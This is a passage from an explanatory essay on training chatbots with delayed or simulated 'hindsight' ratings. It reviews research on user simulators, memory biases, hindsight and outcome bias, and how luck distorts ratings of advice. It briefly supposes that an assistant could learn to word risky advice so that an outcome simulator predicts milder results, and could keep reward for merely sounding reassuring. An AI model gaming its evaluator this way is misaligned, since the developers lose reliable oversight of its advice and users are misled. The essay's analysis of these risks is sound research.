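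The best evidence on whether this matters for training comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant against different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. When the simulated user was a model only prompted to play a user, people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. When it was a model fine-tuned on what real users had written, this rose to 58 percent. On an automated test, using a larger model as the simulated user produced a better assistant only when that model was fine-tuned.

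RLHS used a role-playing customer, yet its gains did carry over to people. The kind of task may explain the difference. Suh and colleagues found the largest gap between the two simulators in creative writing and other open-ended work, and no clear gap in mathematics and coding, where an answer is right or wrong. The question of whether a television has 8K also has a right or wrong answer. If this explanation is correct, the success of RLHS in the shopping task is weak evidence that it would work for relationship advice.

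Training a simulator to imitate users better may not be enough to produce hindsight labels. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a simulator to write replies that a judge cannot distinguish from those of a particular real user. Such a simulator could reproduce a user's next message perfectly and still fail to predict whether she will regret changing jobs. Learning to predict regret would require records of how people felt after similar decisions, and chat logs contain few of those.

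### Simulating further ahead

Most later work on simulated users simulates longer conversations but not what happens after them. Suh and colleagues simulate conversations of up to five exchanges, then have other language models score the assistant. *MIMESIS* also rewards an agent for how a whole conversation goes, and uses the simulated user's thoughts and reactions to guide individual replies. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes simulators that evaluate the assistant in the first person after every turn. These methods can teach an assistant to ask a useful question now and answer better later, but their labels still simulate immediate approval because no simulated user leaves the chat and acts.

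In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider how an answer might affect society over the months or years after a conversation. Their system gives a language model a prompt and a draft answer, and the model predicts a branching series of events that might follow if someone acted on the answer. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and time, then describes how the groups most affected would experience it. The assistant rewrites its answer using these predictions, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewritten version.

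In one example, an engineering manager asks for software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine to pass. The model's first response explained how to build it. After the simulation predicted investigations and public outrage, the revised response strongly advised against it. Sun and colleagues left out names and dates so that the model would not simply recall the Volkswagen emissions scandal, but the story is so distinctive that any model trained on the news could probably still predict the outcome from coverage of the scandal.

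Across three safety benchmarks, the method won more than 70 percent of comparisons with the strongest alternative on average. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, so the result shows that another model found the answers safer, not that the predicted events would have happened. When the researchers catalogued errors in the simulated events, 72 percent were causal, such as an event that did not follow from the one before. The simulator also reads the answer it is evaluating, so the assistant could in principle learn to word risky advice so that the simulator predicts milder outcomes. Sun and colleagues found that long, convoluted prompts designed to hide a harmful request made the predictions less useful.

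Training in a simulated environment can sometimes work better than training in the real one. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) compares training a small model on office tasks in real software with training it in an environment simulated by a language model. The model trained in the simulation scored 64.7 against 60.8 on tasks involving two applications, and 34.5 against 28.6 on tasks involving three. The real environment returned only brief, fixed error messages, while the simulated one explained what had gone wrong, for instance that a meeting overlapped with the lunch break. Raters might benefit in the same way from a simulated outcome that explains why a choice went badly. But the explanation must be correct, and it is much harder to explain correctly why a marriage went badly than why a meeting couldn't be scheduled.

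Training can also combine real and predicted outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer an optional chatbot mode trained for long-term well-being. They suggest asking willing users about regret or progress days or weeks later, first to evaluate the chatbot and then, if the answers prove valid, to train it. Because such answers are scarce, a second model could learn to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation and provide a signal at every turn.

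They recommend potential-based shaping for this, which rewards each turn by the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance that a user will be glad of the advice starts at 50 percent, rises to 70 after a reassuring reply, and falls to 40 after the next one. Ignoring discounting, the two replies receive rewards of +0.2 and −0.3, and the total of −0.1 equals the last prediction minus the first. A reply that raises the prediction only temporarily adds nothing to the total, provided that the real outcome eventually replaces the last prediction. If developers never collect the real outcome, the chatbot keeps any reward it got for sounding reassuring.

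## How accurate are memories of past experiences?

In simulated hindsight, the rater sees an outcome moments before judging it. A real follow-up survey reaches people days or weeks later, when they have to rely more on memory. This matters little for a television, which the shopper can look at while she fills in the survey, but more for a holiday, a medical procedure or an evening of videos, which are over by then.

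The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished between an experiencing self, the person living through each moment, and a remembering self, the same person looking back and judging the whole. To measure how the moments felt, researchers ask people repeatedly during an experience and add up the answers. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) call this sum temporal integration. By this measure, extra moments of misery make an experience worse, which is hard to dispute. To get the remembered judgment, researchers ask "How was it?" afterwards. Most hindsight labels for experiences record the answer to that question, which doesn't always get worse when moments of misery are added.

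### More pain and a better memory

According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past episode roughly by the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end. The episode's length hardly affects their judgment, a finding called duration neglect.

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants read discomfort ratings, from 0 to 10, that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. Two of the episodes were these:

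| Ratings | Length | Total (rating × minutes) | Average of all ratings | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 minutes | 75 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 20 minutes | 95 | 4.75 | 6 |

The longer episode contains all the discomfort of the shorter one plus five more minutes, yet participants judged it much less unpleasant. The peak-end rule predicts this, but so does a plain average of all the ratings, which also falls slightly. Extending the series 2, 2, 8 by five minutes at 5 would tell the two rules apart, because the plain average would rise from 4 to 4.25 while the average of peak and end would fall from 8 to 6.5.

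Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain for themselves. In one trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. The researchers varied the order of the trials. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 students picked the longer one.

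This result came mostly from the students who had felt the water ease. Of the 21 whose reported discomfort fell by at least two points (on a scale from 0 to 14) during the extra 30 seconds, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second experiment without moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 people chose it. Across both experiments, 46 of 69 people chose the long trial. If they had all chosen by coin toss, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1 percent of the time. On average, the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they didn't use this knowledge when they chose.

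### Colonoscopies

Redelmeier et al. (1996) found a similar pattern in patients who rated their pain during a colonoscopy and judged the total afterwards. The judgments followed the worst pain and the pain of the last three minutes. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad. The doctors and nurses who watched also neglected duration in their estimates, so asking an observer instead of the patient would not have solved the problem.

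Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, followed this with a randomised trial of 682 outpatients. For about half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which prolonged the procedure but made its ending less painful. Nobody told the patients which version they had received.

| | Usual ending | Prolonged ending |
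|---|---|---|
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Length in minutes | 26.8 | 27.6 |
| Remembered discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The trial shows that a gentler ending improves the memory, though only by about a fifth of a standard deviation. It is weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people remember a more painful experience as less painful. Total pain, calculated as average pain multiplied by length, was about 99 for the usual ending and 97 for the prolonged one, because the second group happened to report slightly less pain from the start.

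The difference in return rates could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' earlier colonoscopies, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor had found. Nearly nine in ten patients had also received midazolam, a sedative that impairs memory. But among patients who had no anaesthetic, the length of the procedure was still almost unrelated to remembered discomfort.

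The trial also casts some doubt on the special role of peaks and endings. Remembered discomfort correlated 0.56 with average pain over the whole procedure, 0.44 with the worst pain and 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 results from many kinds of experience and found that the peak and end together correlated 0.58 with people's later judgments of the experience. They regard this as strong support for the peak-end rule, but the overall average predicted those judgments about as well. Duration had essentially no effect. Duration neglect is therefore better established than the idea that people attend only to the peak and the end.

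For a video feed, duration neglect is the bigger problem. If people rate an evening by how good it typically felt, three hours of fairly good videos get the same label as half an hour of them, and a recommender trained on such labels learns nothing about when to stop. But the phone users Guo and colleagues studied regretted longer sessions more. Perhaps a question about regret, unlike "How was it?", makes people think of what else they could have done with the time. The day's screenshots may also have reminded them how long they had spent.

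### Holidays in retrospect

Memory can also make an experience seem better than it felt. Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues (1997), in *Temporal Adjustments in the evaluation of events*, questioned people before, during and after a trip to Europe, a Thanksgiving holiday and a three-week bicycle tour of California. In all three cases, people expected to enjoy themselves more than they did, and within days they remembered the event more favourably than they had rated it at the time. Mitchell and colleagues call this the "rosy view". According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Vacation*, 5 percent of the cyclists expected to be disappointed and 61 percent reported disappointment during the tour, but as little as a week later only 11 percent remembered having been disappointed. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a cyclist can be disappointed by one rainy day but not by the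 tour as a whole.

Memories can also be worse than the experience was. In the same article, the psychologist Ed Diener drove his daughter to the airport on the last morning of a holiday in Cancun. His wife came out of the shower to find a hotel employee in their seventh-floor room. He had climbed in from a ledge because the staff thought the family had left without paying. Diener estimates that the holiday was 99 percent pleasant, but he remembers only this incident and never wants to go back to Cancun. A recommender that used his verdict as a label for Cancun would learn the wrong thing, though the verdict seems fair as a label for the hotel.

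In *What to Do on Spring Break?*, Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003) gave students handheld computers that prompted them to report their feelings seven times a day during a holiday. They compared the reports of 41 students with what those students remembered up to four weeks later. The students remembered more of both pleasant and unpleasant feelings than they had reported at the time. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people forget the many neutral moments in between, which resembles the focalism in people's forecasts.

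The students' expectations also influenced what they remembered, independently of what they had felt during the holiday. This is a problem for hindsight labels, which are supposed to correct people's forecasts. If someone partly reconstructs a holiday from what she expected, her later verdict will agree with her forecast even where the forecast was wrong. Schwarz and Xu (2011), in *Why don't we learn from poor choices?*, argue that this kind of agreement between expectation, choice and memory makes it hard for consumers to learn from experience. A match between immediate and later ratings is therefore not enough to show that the immediate ratings were right.

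### Remembering the chosen option as better

Many labels compare two options, one of which the person chose. Mather, Shafir and Johnson (2000), in *Misremembrance of Options Past*, tested how well people remember such pairs. In one scenario, 142 students chose between two imaginary job candidates, each with four good features, such as "quite intelligent", and four bad ones, such as "easily discouraged". After spending five minutes on an unrelated questionnaire, the students saw these features again, mixed with four new ones, and said whether each was new or which candidate it had belonged to.

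The students' answers favoured the candidate they had picked. Mather and colleagues scored this bias, with zero meaning that choice had no effect on memory. It was 0.22 standard deviations for the job candidates, and between 0.22 and 0.44 in similar tests with blind dates and roommates. People mostly credited the chosen option with good features that belonged to the other one. In some scenarios they also credited it with good features that had belonged to neither, so paying more attention to its strengths when choosing cannot fully explain the bias.

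In *Memory attributions for choices*, Henkel and Mather gave some participants a false reminder of which option they had chosen. These participants remembered more favourably the option they now believed they had chosen. People seem to infer, without noticing, that they must have picked the better option.

In training data, this error favours whatever the system recommended. Suppose a chatbot recommends one of two potential roommates and the user follows its advice. A month later, she misremembers which of them offered to lend her a car, attributing the offer to the roommate she chose, and says the advice was good. Her label then shows less regret than it would if she remembered accurately. But all the choices in these experiments were hypothetical. Mather and colleagues think the wish to have chosen well could strengthen the bias in real life, while people's richer memories of important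 decisions could weaken it.

### When the delay changes the rating

If memories change over time, two ratings collected after different delays are not quite comparable. Hotel guests tend to give higher ratings when they write their reviews some time after the stay, although the effect doesn't grow steadily with the delay. Suppose a guest would give hotel A 2.8 stars and hotel B 2.5 if she rated both at checkout, and that waiting a month adds half a star. If she rates A at checkout and B a month later, B gets 3.0, and a reward model is trained to score B above A.

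Developers can avoid this by sending every survey after the same delay, or by recording the delay so that the model can correct for it. Neither method removes random inconsistency, like that of MovieLens members when they rated the same film twice. A uniform delay exposes both options to similar errors, but it doesn't make the memories accurate.

### Is the memory what matters?

A remembered verdict arguably doesn't need to match how people felt at the time, because people act on what they remember. Wirtz and colleagues asked the students in their study, about five weeks after the holiday, whether they would take the same trip again. The students' memories of the trip predicted their answers. After controlling for memory, neither their expectations nor their feelings during the trip detectably improved the prediction, even though the average of dozens of momentary reports was a much more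 reliable measurement.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because "I was satisfied with this vacation" and "Would you take this same vacation over again?" are nearly the same question, and the students answered them about a week apart. They also only stated a wish and did not have to book anything. With 41 students, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect of the momentary feelings.

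Even if memory predicts choices perfectly, it may not measure how well those choices serve people. The students in the cold-water experiment almost always chose the trial they remembered as easier, and for most of them that was the trial with more pain. Kahneman and colleagues call this a mistake. They doubt that anyone would have kept his hand in the water after 60 seconds if offered a dry towel instead, and no student mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. People's memories are therefore the better guide to which trial they will pick again, but the ratings they gave while their hands were in the water are the better guide to which trial hurt less.

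Still, memories can be part of what makes an experience valuable. Mitchell's team suggests that people may go on holiday partly because they will enjoy anticipating and remembering it for longer than the holiday lasts. An extra minute of mild discomfort during cancer screening may also be worthwhile if it leaves patients with a less unpleasant memory and so makes them return for the next screening. Kahneman and colleagues point out that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain merely to improve a memory, yet patients who had experienced both versions of a procedure would probably prefer to repeat the longer one. They leave open which preference should count. A fully informed person would know both how the moments felt and how she would remember them, so neither measurement alone captures her reflective preference.

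### Helping people remember

The most direct remedy is to ask people during the experience, but this is a lot of work for them. Wirtz and colleagues asked 13 questions seven times a day, or more than 700 questions over an eight-day holiday. They lost three of their 46 paid participants, two because their devices broke and one because he travelled without his. Constant questions may also change the experience, and answers given during an event measure immediate approval rather than reflective preferences.

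The day reconstruction method, which Kahneman helped to develop, avoids the interruptions. People divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each one. Researchers also record how long each episode lasted, so they can weight the ratings by time instead of relying on people to do so. The method takes far longer than giving a star rating, and people have to complete it while they still remember the day in detail, so it would suit a small panel of volunteers better than a pop-up survey for millions of users.

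Developers can also show people a record of what happened. Guo and colleagues used screenshots, and the browser extension BITE displayed the old chatbot conversation beside the new rating form. A record should prevent many of the errors that Mather and colleagues found, since a user who can reread the two descriptions doesn't have to remember which roommate had the car. But neither study included a group that rated without the record, so they don't show how much it helped. Keeping screenshots of people's phone use also seriously intrudes on their privacy.

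Records are less likely to correct duration neglect. Wirtz and colleagues recount that people in the cold-water task still preferred to repeat the trial they remembered as less painful, even after researchers explained how the two trials differed. A developer who cares about duration should therefore measure it separately and decide openly how much it should count. Measuring it is very easy for a feed or a chatbot.

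## Does a good or bad result distort the rating of advice?

Someone who remembers an experience perfectly can still misjudge the advice that led to it, because the result depended partly on luck. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that 90 minutes is enough time to change planes, which is true 98 times out of 100 at this airport, but a storm closes the runway and she misses her connection. She may now feel that anyone could have seen the storm coming. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was after learning it, and it changes the odds she thinks the chatbot faced. Or she may accept that the risk was only 2 percent and still call the advice bad because it ended badly. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by a result that the decider could not have known.

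### Knowing how the war ended

In the classic experiment on hindsight bias, Fischhoff (1975, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*) gave students in Israel a 150-word account of the campaign that the British in India began against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The students estimated the probability of four possible endings. One group read only the account, and each of the other four groups also read a different ending, presented as true. Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57 percent. Fischhoff ran six such tests, using this war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an ending raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

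Some of that rise could be sensible, since a reader might learn something about colonial wars from an ending. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 more students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened. They still rated the reported endings 9.2 points more likely than people who really didn't know.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to the remark that British officers had learned caution after early defeats. A user who rereads an old chatbot conversation after a bad result may likewise find warning signs that nobody would have noticed at the time. Showing people the record corrects their memory of what was said, but they may still interpret it in light of the result.

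Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda et al. (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. FORRT's replication record, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success and two failures. But the two failed replications added the same extension on depressive symptoms and report their main result in almost the same sentence, so they may be one set of data. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) points to many later studies that found the bias in other settings, including real-world ones, but it is less certain how strongly the bias affects readers of short stories about strangers.

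### The surgeon's luck

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether results affect people's judgments of a decision even when the probabilities are fixed. They described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Twenty students rated the decision itself, "the quality of thinking that went into it", from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

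Two much larger studies have repeated this scenario. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) is a preregistered replication with 692 people. Each saw only one version, whereas the original students saw both and often remembered their earlier answer. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, includes the scenario twice.

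| Ratings of the physician's decision | Patient lives | Patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Aiyer and colleagues | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, first wave | 1.66 | 0.88 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, fourth wave | 1.64 | 1.04 |

Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 1.10 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. The gap was 0.77 when the patient made the decision instead of the physician. In *Twin-2K-500*, the stated risk of death seems to have been 8 percent in the successful version and 2 percent in the fatal one. If so, people gave the safer decision a lower rating.

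Raters may think that results ought to count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said that results should not count but showed the bias anyway. In the replication, by contrast, only 44 of 705 people said that one should disregard the result, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher when the patient lived. Most people apparently don't separate "Was this a good decision?" from "Did it turn out well?", so a follow-up survey that asks the first question will partly get answers to the second.

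Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the question of whether to trust an adviser again. They asked 111 students in Baron's course on thinking and decision-making to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 for a red card. The classmate chose twice and either won both times or lost both times. After the wins, 18 students became more willing to let the classmate keep choosing and one became less willing. After the losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing.

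### When a bad result is fair evidence

Lowering a rating after a bad result is sometimes justified. If a rater doesn't know what the decider knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect that the decision was careless. The television shopper, whose set turned out to lack 8K, is right to lower her rating. Baron and Hershey's raters, however, knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so they learned nothing more about his thinking from the death.

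Users rarely know what information a chatbot had when it gave its advice, so most hindsight labels will mix reasonable inference with outcome bias. A developer cannot separate the two in a single rating, since the stranded traveller's two stars would look the same if the chatbot had invented the 90 minutes.

### Unfair ratings with a fair average

Outcome bias seems to make hindsight labels a poor basis for training. Reckless advice followed by good luck gets a higher rating than good advice followed by bad luck, and training then moves the model towards the reckless advice.

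According to learning theory, individual training labels can be unfair as long as they are fair on average. Suppose that a piece of advice leads to results of varying utility U (how good each result is for the person), and that everyone's rating equals a + bU, where a and b are fixed numbers and b is positive. As ratings accumulate, their average approaches a + bE[U], where E[U] is the expected utility, so ranking advice by average rating is the same as ranking it by expected utility. The two-star rating was unfair to the adviser whose client met the storm, but across thousands of travellers, storms occur about as often as expected.

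On this view, raters who disregard luck are a problem. If every traveller who missed a connection gave five stars because the odds had been good, the ratings would contain no information about how often people miss connections. Real raters partly disregard luck. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, the patient's death lowered the physician's average rating by only 1.36 points on a scale that spans six, leaving it on the "correct" side of zero. If people who didn't know the risk gave these same ratings, a rise in the death rate from 8 to 30 percent would lower the average rating only from 1.70 to 1.40.

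The reply therefore holds only if the results in the data are a fair sample of the results that the advice produces, and the ratings rise linearly with utility.

### Skipping the insurance

Even when both conditions hold, a small sample can mislead. Suppose a chatbot can advise travellers to buy medical insurance or to skip it. Insured travellers always get a utility of 0.6. Uninsured travellers save the premium and get 0.7 if they stay healthy, but one in ten faces a hospital bill and gets −2. The expected utility of skipping the insurance is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.43, so buying it is the better advice.

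With five ratings of the risky advice, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that none of the travellers fell ill. In that case, the risky advice averages 0.7 and looks better than the safe advice.

| Ratings of the risky advice | Chance that it looks better |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.8% |

The chance of a wrong ranking does not fall steadily as the number of ratings grows. With up to 27 ratings, a single hospital bill is enough to remove the risky advice's lead. With 28, one bill is no longer enough, so the chance jumps from 6 to 22 percent before falling again.

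Developers seldom have even five ratings of identical advice. A reward model compensates by pooling ratings of similar advice, so thousands of conversations about insurance could contribute to one estimate. But optimisation counteracts this by favouring advice whose ratings are too high by chance, just as it favoured the remedies that a simulator overrated. Among ten equally risky suggestions with five ratings each, at least one will almost certainly have only good ratings.

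### Where averaging fails

Rare disasters take far more data to detect. Suppose the hospital bill hits one traveller in 1,000 instead of one in ten, and is so ruinous that the expected utility is still 0.43. After 100 ratings, there is a 90 percent chance that no bill has appeared. A developer would need about 3,000 ratings to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, and the people worst affected may be the least likely to answer a survey. A large sample also adds little information when everyone's outcome depends on the same event. If a chatbot tells 10,000 people to put their savings into property and prices rise that year, their 10,000 positive ratings amount to little more than a single observation of the market.

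More data do not help if the ratings are out of proportion to utility. On a five-star scale where 5 stands for a utility of 0.7 and 1 stands for −2, the insured traveller's 0.6 should get 4.85 stars. If she gives four, because nothing went wrong but she did pay a premium, the safe advice averages 4 and the risky advice 4.6, so the ratings wrongly favour the risky advice.

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which make the problem worse. If a developer pairs one insured traveller with one uninsured traveller and records who was better off, the uninsured one wins nine times out of ten. The Bradley–Terry formula then scores the advice to skip insurance log 9, or about 2.2 points, higher than the advice to buy it. Collecting more data doesn't remove this lead, and the size of the hospital bill doesn't affect it.

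*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when a factor hidden from the reward model affects people's preferences, training on comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how often it beats the alternatives. Training directly on utilities would rank them by expected utility. Borda count tends to give too little weight to very good and very bad results. Luck is also hidden from the reward model, though the paper's example is about differences between people. In it, a minority of low-income students care a great deal about information on a grant, and training on comparisons gives their interest too little weight.

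People also reward the wrong option in this situation when they are paying with real money. *Outcome bias and risk taking in a principal agent setting* (Loewenfeld, 2025) describes an experiment in which an agent chooses between two lotteries for a principal, who sees the choice and both results before deciding whether to pay a bonus. One lottery is better by a strict standard, because it is at least as likely as the other to pay any given amount or more, yet it usually pays less. For example, suppose one die roll decides both lotteries. Lottery B pays the number rolled, and lottery A pays one less than that, except that a roll of one pays 7. A's prizes are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 and B's are 1 to 6, so A is better, but B pays more on five rolls out of six.

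Loewenfeld found that principals preferred the better lottery but paid bonuses more often for the worse one. (One sentence in the abstract names the better lottery here, evidently by mistake, since the rest describes an incentive to choose badly.) Agents expected the worse lottery to earn more bonuses, yet most still chose the better one. A model trained by reinforcement learning on these bonuses would probably learn to choose the worse one. Nearly all principals were either almost fully biased or almost fully unbiased, which suggests that developers might be able to identify the raters whose judgments of a decision they can trust.

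The result of advice also depends on who receives it. Suppose exercise plan A works for 80 percent of motivated people and 30 percent of everyone else, while plan B works for 85 and 40 percent. B is better for both groups. But if 90 percent of A's users are motivated and only 30 percent of B's are, A succeeds 75 percent of the time and B 54 percent, so A looks better. Recommending the plans at random would remove this error, as would comparing equally motivated people, if the developer can measure motivation. If most people can't keep to a plan, however, the label should still count their failures, because they are part of what happens when the plan is recommended.

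Finally, advice produces a result only if someone follows it. A chatbot might tell 100 people to leave their jobs and start a business. The 20 with savings do so, and 15 of them are glad. A reward model trained on those 20 will score the advice highly, although the other 80 may have ignored it for good reasons. Warnings have the opposite problem, because a customer who heeds a warning about a fraudulent investment may never see the loss she avoided.

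Telling people what they missed would supply that information, but it would also let luck affect their ratings in another way. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey described a man who chose a certain $200 over an 80 percent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have won. Likewise, most insured travellers stay healthy, and some of them will resent having paid for insurance they didn't use.

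### Rating the decision before the result

The simplest way to keep luck out of a judgment of the adviser is to ask for the judgment before the result is known. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, tested this with real payments. One player, the agent, spent money to raise another player's chance of winning a prize. The second player, the principal, saw exactly how much the agent had spent and could pay to punish the agent. When principals also knew whether they had won, they punished bad luck as heavily as a drop in spending of 1.4 standard deviations. When they had to decide before learning the result, their punishments were twice as responsive to the agent's spending.

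Most people don't choose this protection. Nearly 90 percent of principals looked at the result first when looking was free, and 30 percent were willing to pay to see it. Agents understood the bias better. When they controlled what the principal saw, they were nearly twice as likely to reveal good luck as bad. A company could exploit the bias in a similar way by choosing when to send its follow-up survey.

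When Brownback and Kuhn had uninvolved people decide on the punishment, luck affected their decisions as much as it affected those of the people involved. Some of the bias seems to come from beliefs about character, since other outsiders guessed that lucky agents made more effort in general. Hiring experts to review a chatbot's advice will therefore help only if they don't know how it turned out. The user usually knows, so a blind rating has to come from someone else or be made on the day of the conversation. A rating made that day has all the problems of immediate approval unless the rater can check the facts.

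### Separate scores for process and result

Developers could ask for separate scores for the adviser's reasoning, given what it could have known, and for the result. In the insurance example, a reviewer who knows about the one-in-ten risk can reject the risky advice on the first day. If nobody knows the risk, only results can reveal it. The two scores work best together because results from many users show reviewers which risks they have misjudged.

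Even when people rate an investment adviser's decision and its result on separate scales, they rate the decision higher after a lucky result. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce it. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and colleagues (2016), who did reduce outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for a judgment.

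Language models could score the process more cheaply, but they have similar weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the known biases of AI judges, meaning they may overlook reasoning errors and consider only whether the final answer is correct. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites Matsuura and colleagues (2026), who found shifts consistent with hindsight bias when models compared clinical timelines. One practical advantage of a model over a person is that a developer can start it afresh and leave the result out of the prompt, though this works only if the result wasn't in its training data.

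### Simulating the rare result

Collecting more samples reduces the effect of luck, but the dataset may still lack rare disasters. Simulated hindsight could supply them. A developer could simulate both of the uninsured traveller's possible results, have someone rate each, and weight the ratings by probability. With proportional ratings, the weighted average is 0.43, with no sampling error. If the developer shows raters the disaster more often than it happens, the weights must correct for that.

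The answer then depends on how accurately the simulator estimates the risk. Skipping the insurance is the worse advice only if the chance of a hospital bill is above 3.7 percent. A simulator that puts that chance at 3 percent would give the risky advice a value of 0.62 and rate it above the safe advice.

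## Does what people regret change as time passes?

Collecting more ratings averages out luck but does not remove an error that most raters share. People tend to regret a bad result more when they caused it by changing something than when they left things as they were. Some psychologists believe this difference reverses over the years. If they are right, a developer could change which advice gets the better ratings just by changing when it surveys people.

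### Two shareholders

Paul owns shares in company A. He considered switching to company B but decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Both men now learn that they would be $1,200 better off with shares in B.

Suppose two investors own the same shares and have missed the same gain, but George switched into his shares while the other man kept the ones he had. Most people think George feels worse. Kahneman and Tversky (1982), in *Psychology of Preferences*, observed that a loss tends to cause more intense regret when it follows from an action than from inaction or a missed opportunity. According to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, 92 percent of people picked George. Later samples were less unanimous. Itzkin, Van Dijk and Azar (2016), in *At Least I Tried*, put the scenario to 330 Israelis, and 74.5 percent attributed more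 regret to the man who switched.

One explanation is that people find it easier to imagine a different outcome when someone has done something unusual, and they usually regard staying put as normal. If so, the effect should weaken where action is normal. Feldman and Albarracín (2016), in *Norm theory and the action-effect*, tested this with 76 Americans by describing Paul and George as employees of an investment firm. When the firm prized caution, 88 percent said that George, who had acted, would feel more regret. When it prized initiative, only 56 percent did. Among those told nothing about the firm's attitude, the figure was 72 percent. Itzkin and colleagues found a similar influence when things had already gone badly before the decision. In that scenario, only 44.8 percent attributed more regret to the person who acted. This matters for chatbots because people often ask for career advice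 when something has gone wrong at work, and they may then be less inclined to blame themselves for having left.

The effect also depends on whether acting means changing an existing situation or starting something new. In *Impact of Actor's Initial State of Engagement in a Course of Action* (Sepehrinia, Nejat and Baniyaghoub, 2023), people expected more regret from someone who had switched jobs, courses or investments than from someone who had stuck with them. When neither person had a job, course or investment to begin with, the difference in expected regret between acting and not acting was too small to detect. Han, Quadflieg and Ludwig (2023), in *Decision avoidance and post-decision regret*, pooled results from 13 papers and found that keeping things as they were reduced regret by 0.45 standard deviations, but it was unclear whether merely doing nothing reduced it. Advice to leave a job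 is therefore more likely to get an unfairly low rating than advice to take up a hobby.

### Looking back on a lifetime

When people look back on their lives, they often regret something they never did. The American Regret Project (2022), a survey for the writer Daniel Pink, asked 4,489 Americans to describe one significant regret and say whether it mostly involved an action or an inaction. Of the respondents, 57.1 percent said inaction, 35.9 percent said action, and the rest were unsure.

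Gilovich and Medvec (1994), in *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, had noticed the same conflict between lifetime regrets and the story of the two shareholders. They proposed that actions cause more pain in the short term and failures to act cause more in the long run. In one study, they asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of their biggest regrets of action and inaction, from the past week and from their whole life, and to say which they regretted more in each period. For the past week, 17 chose the action and 15 the inaction. For their whole life, 5 chose the action and 27 the inaction.

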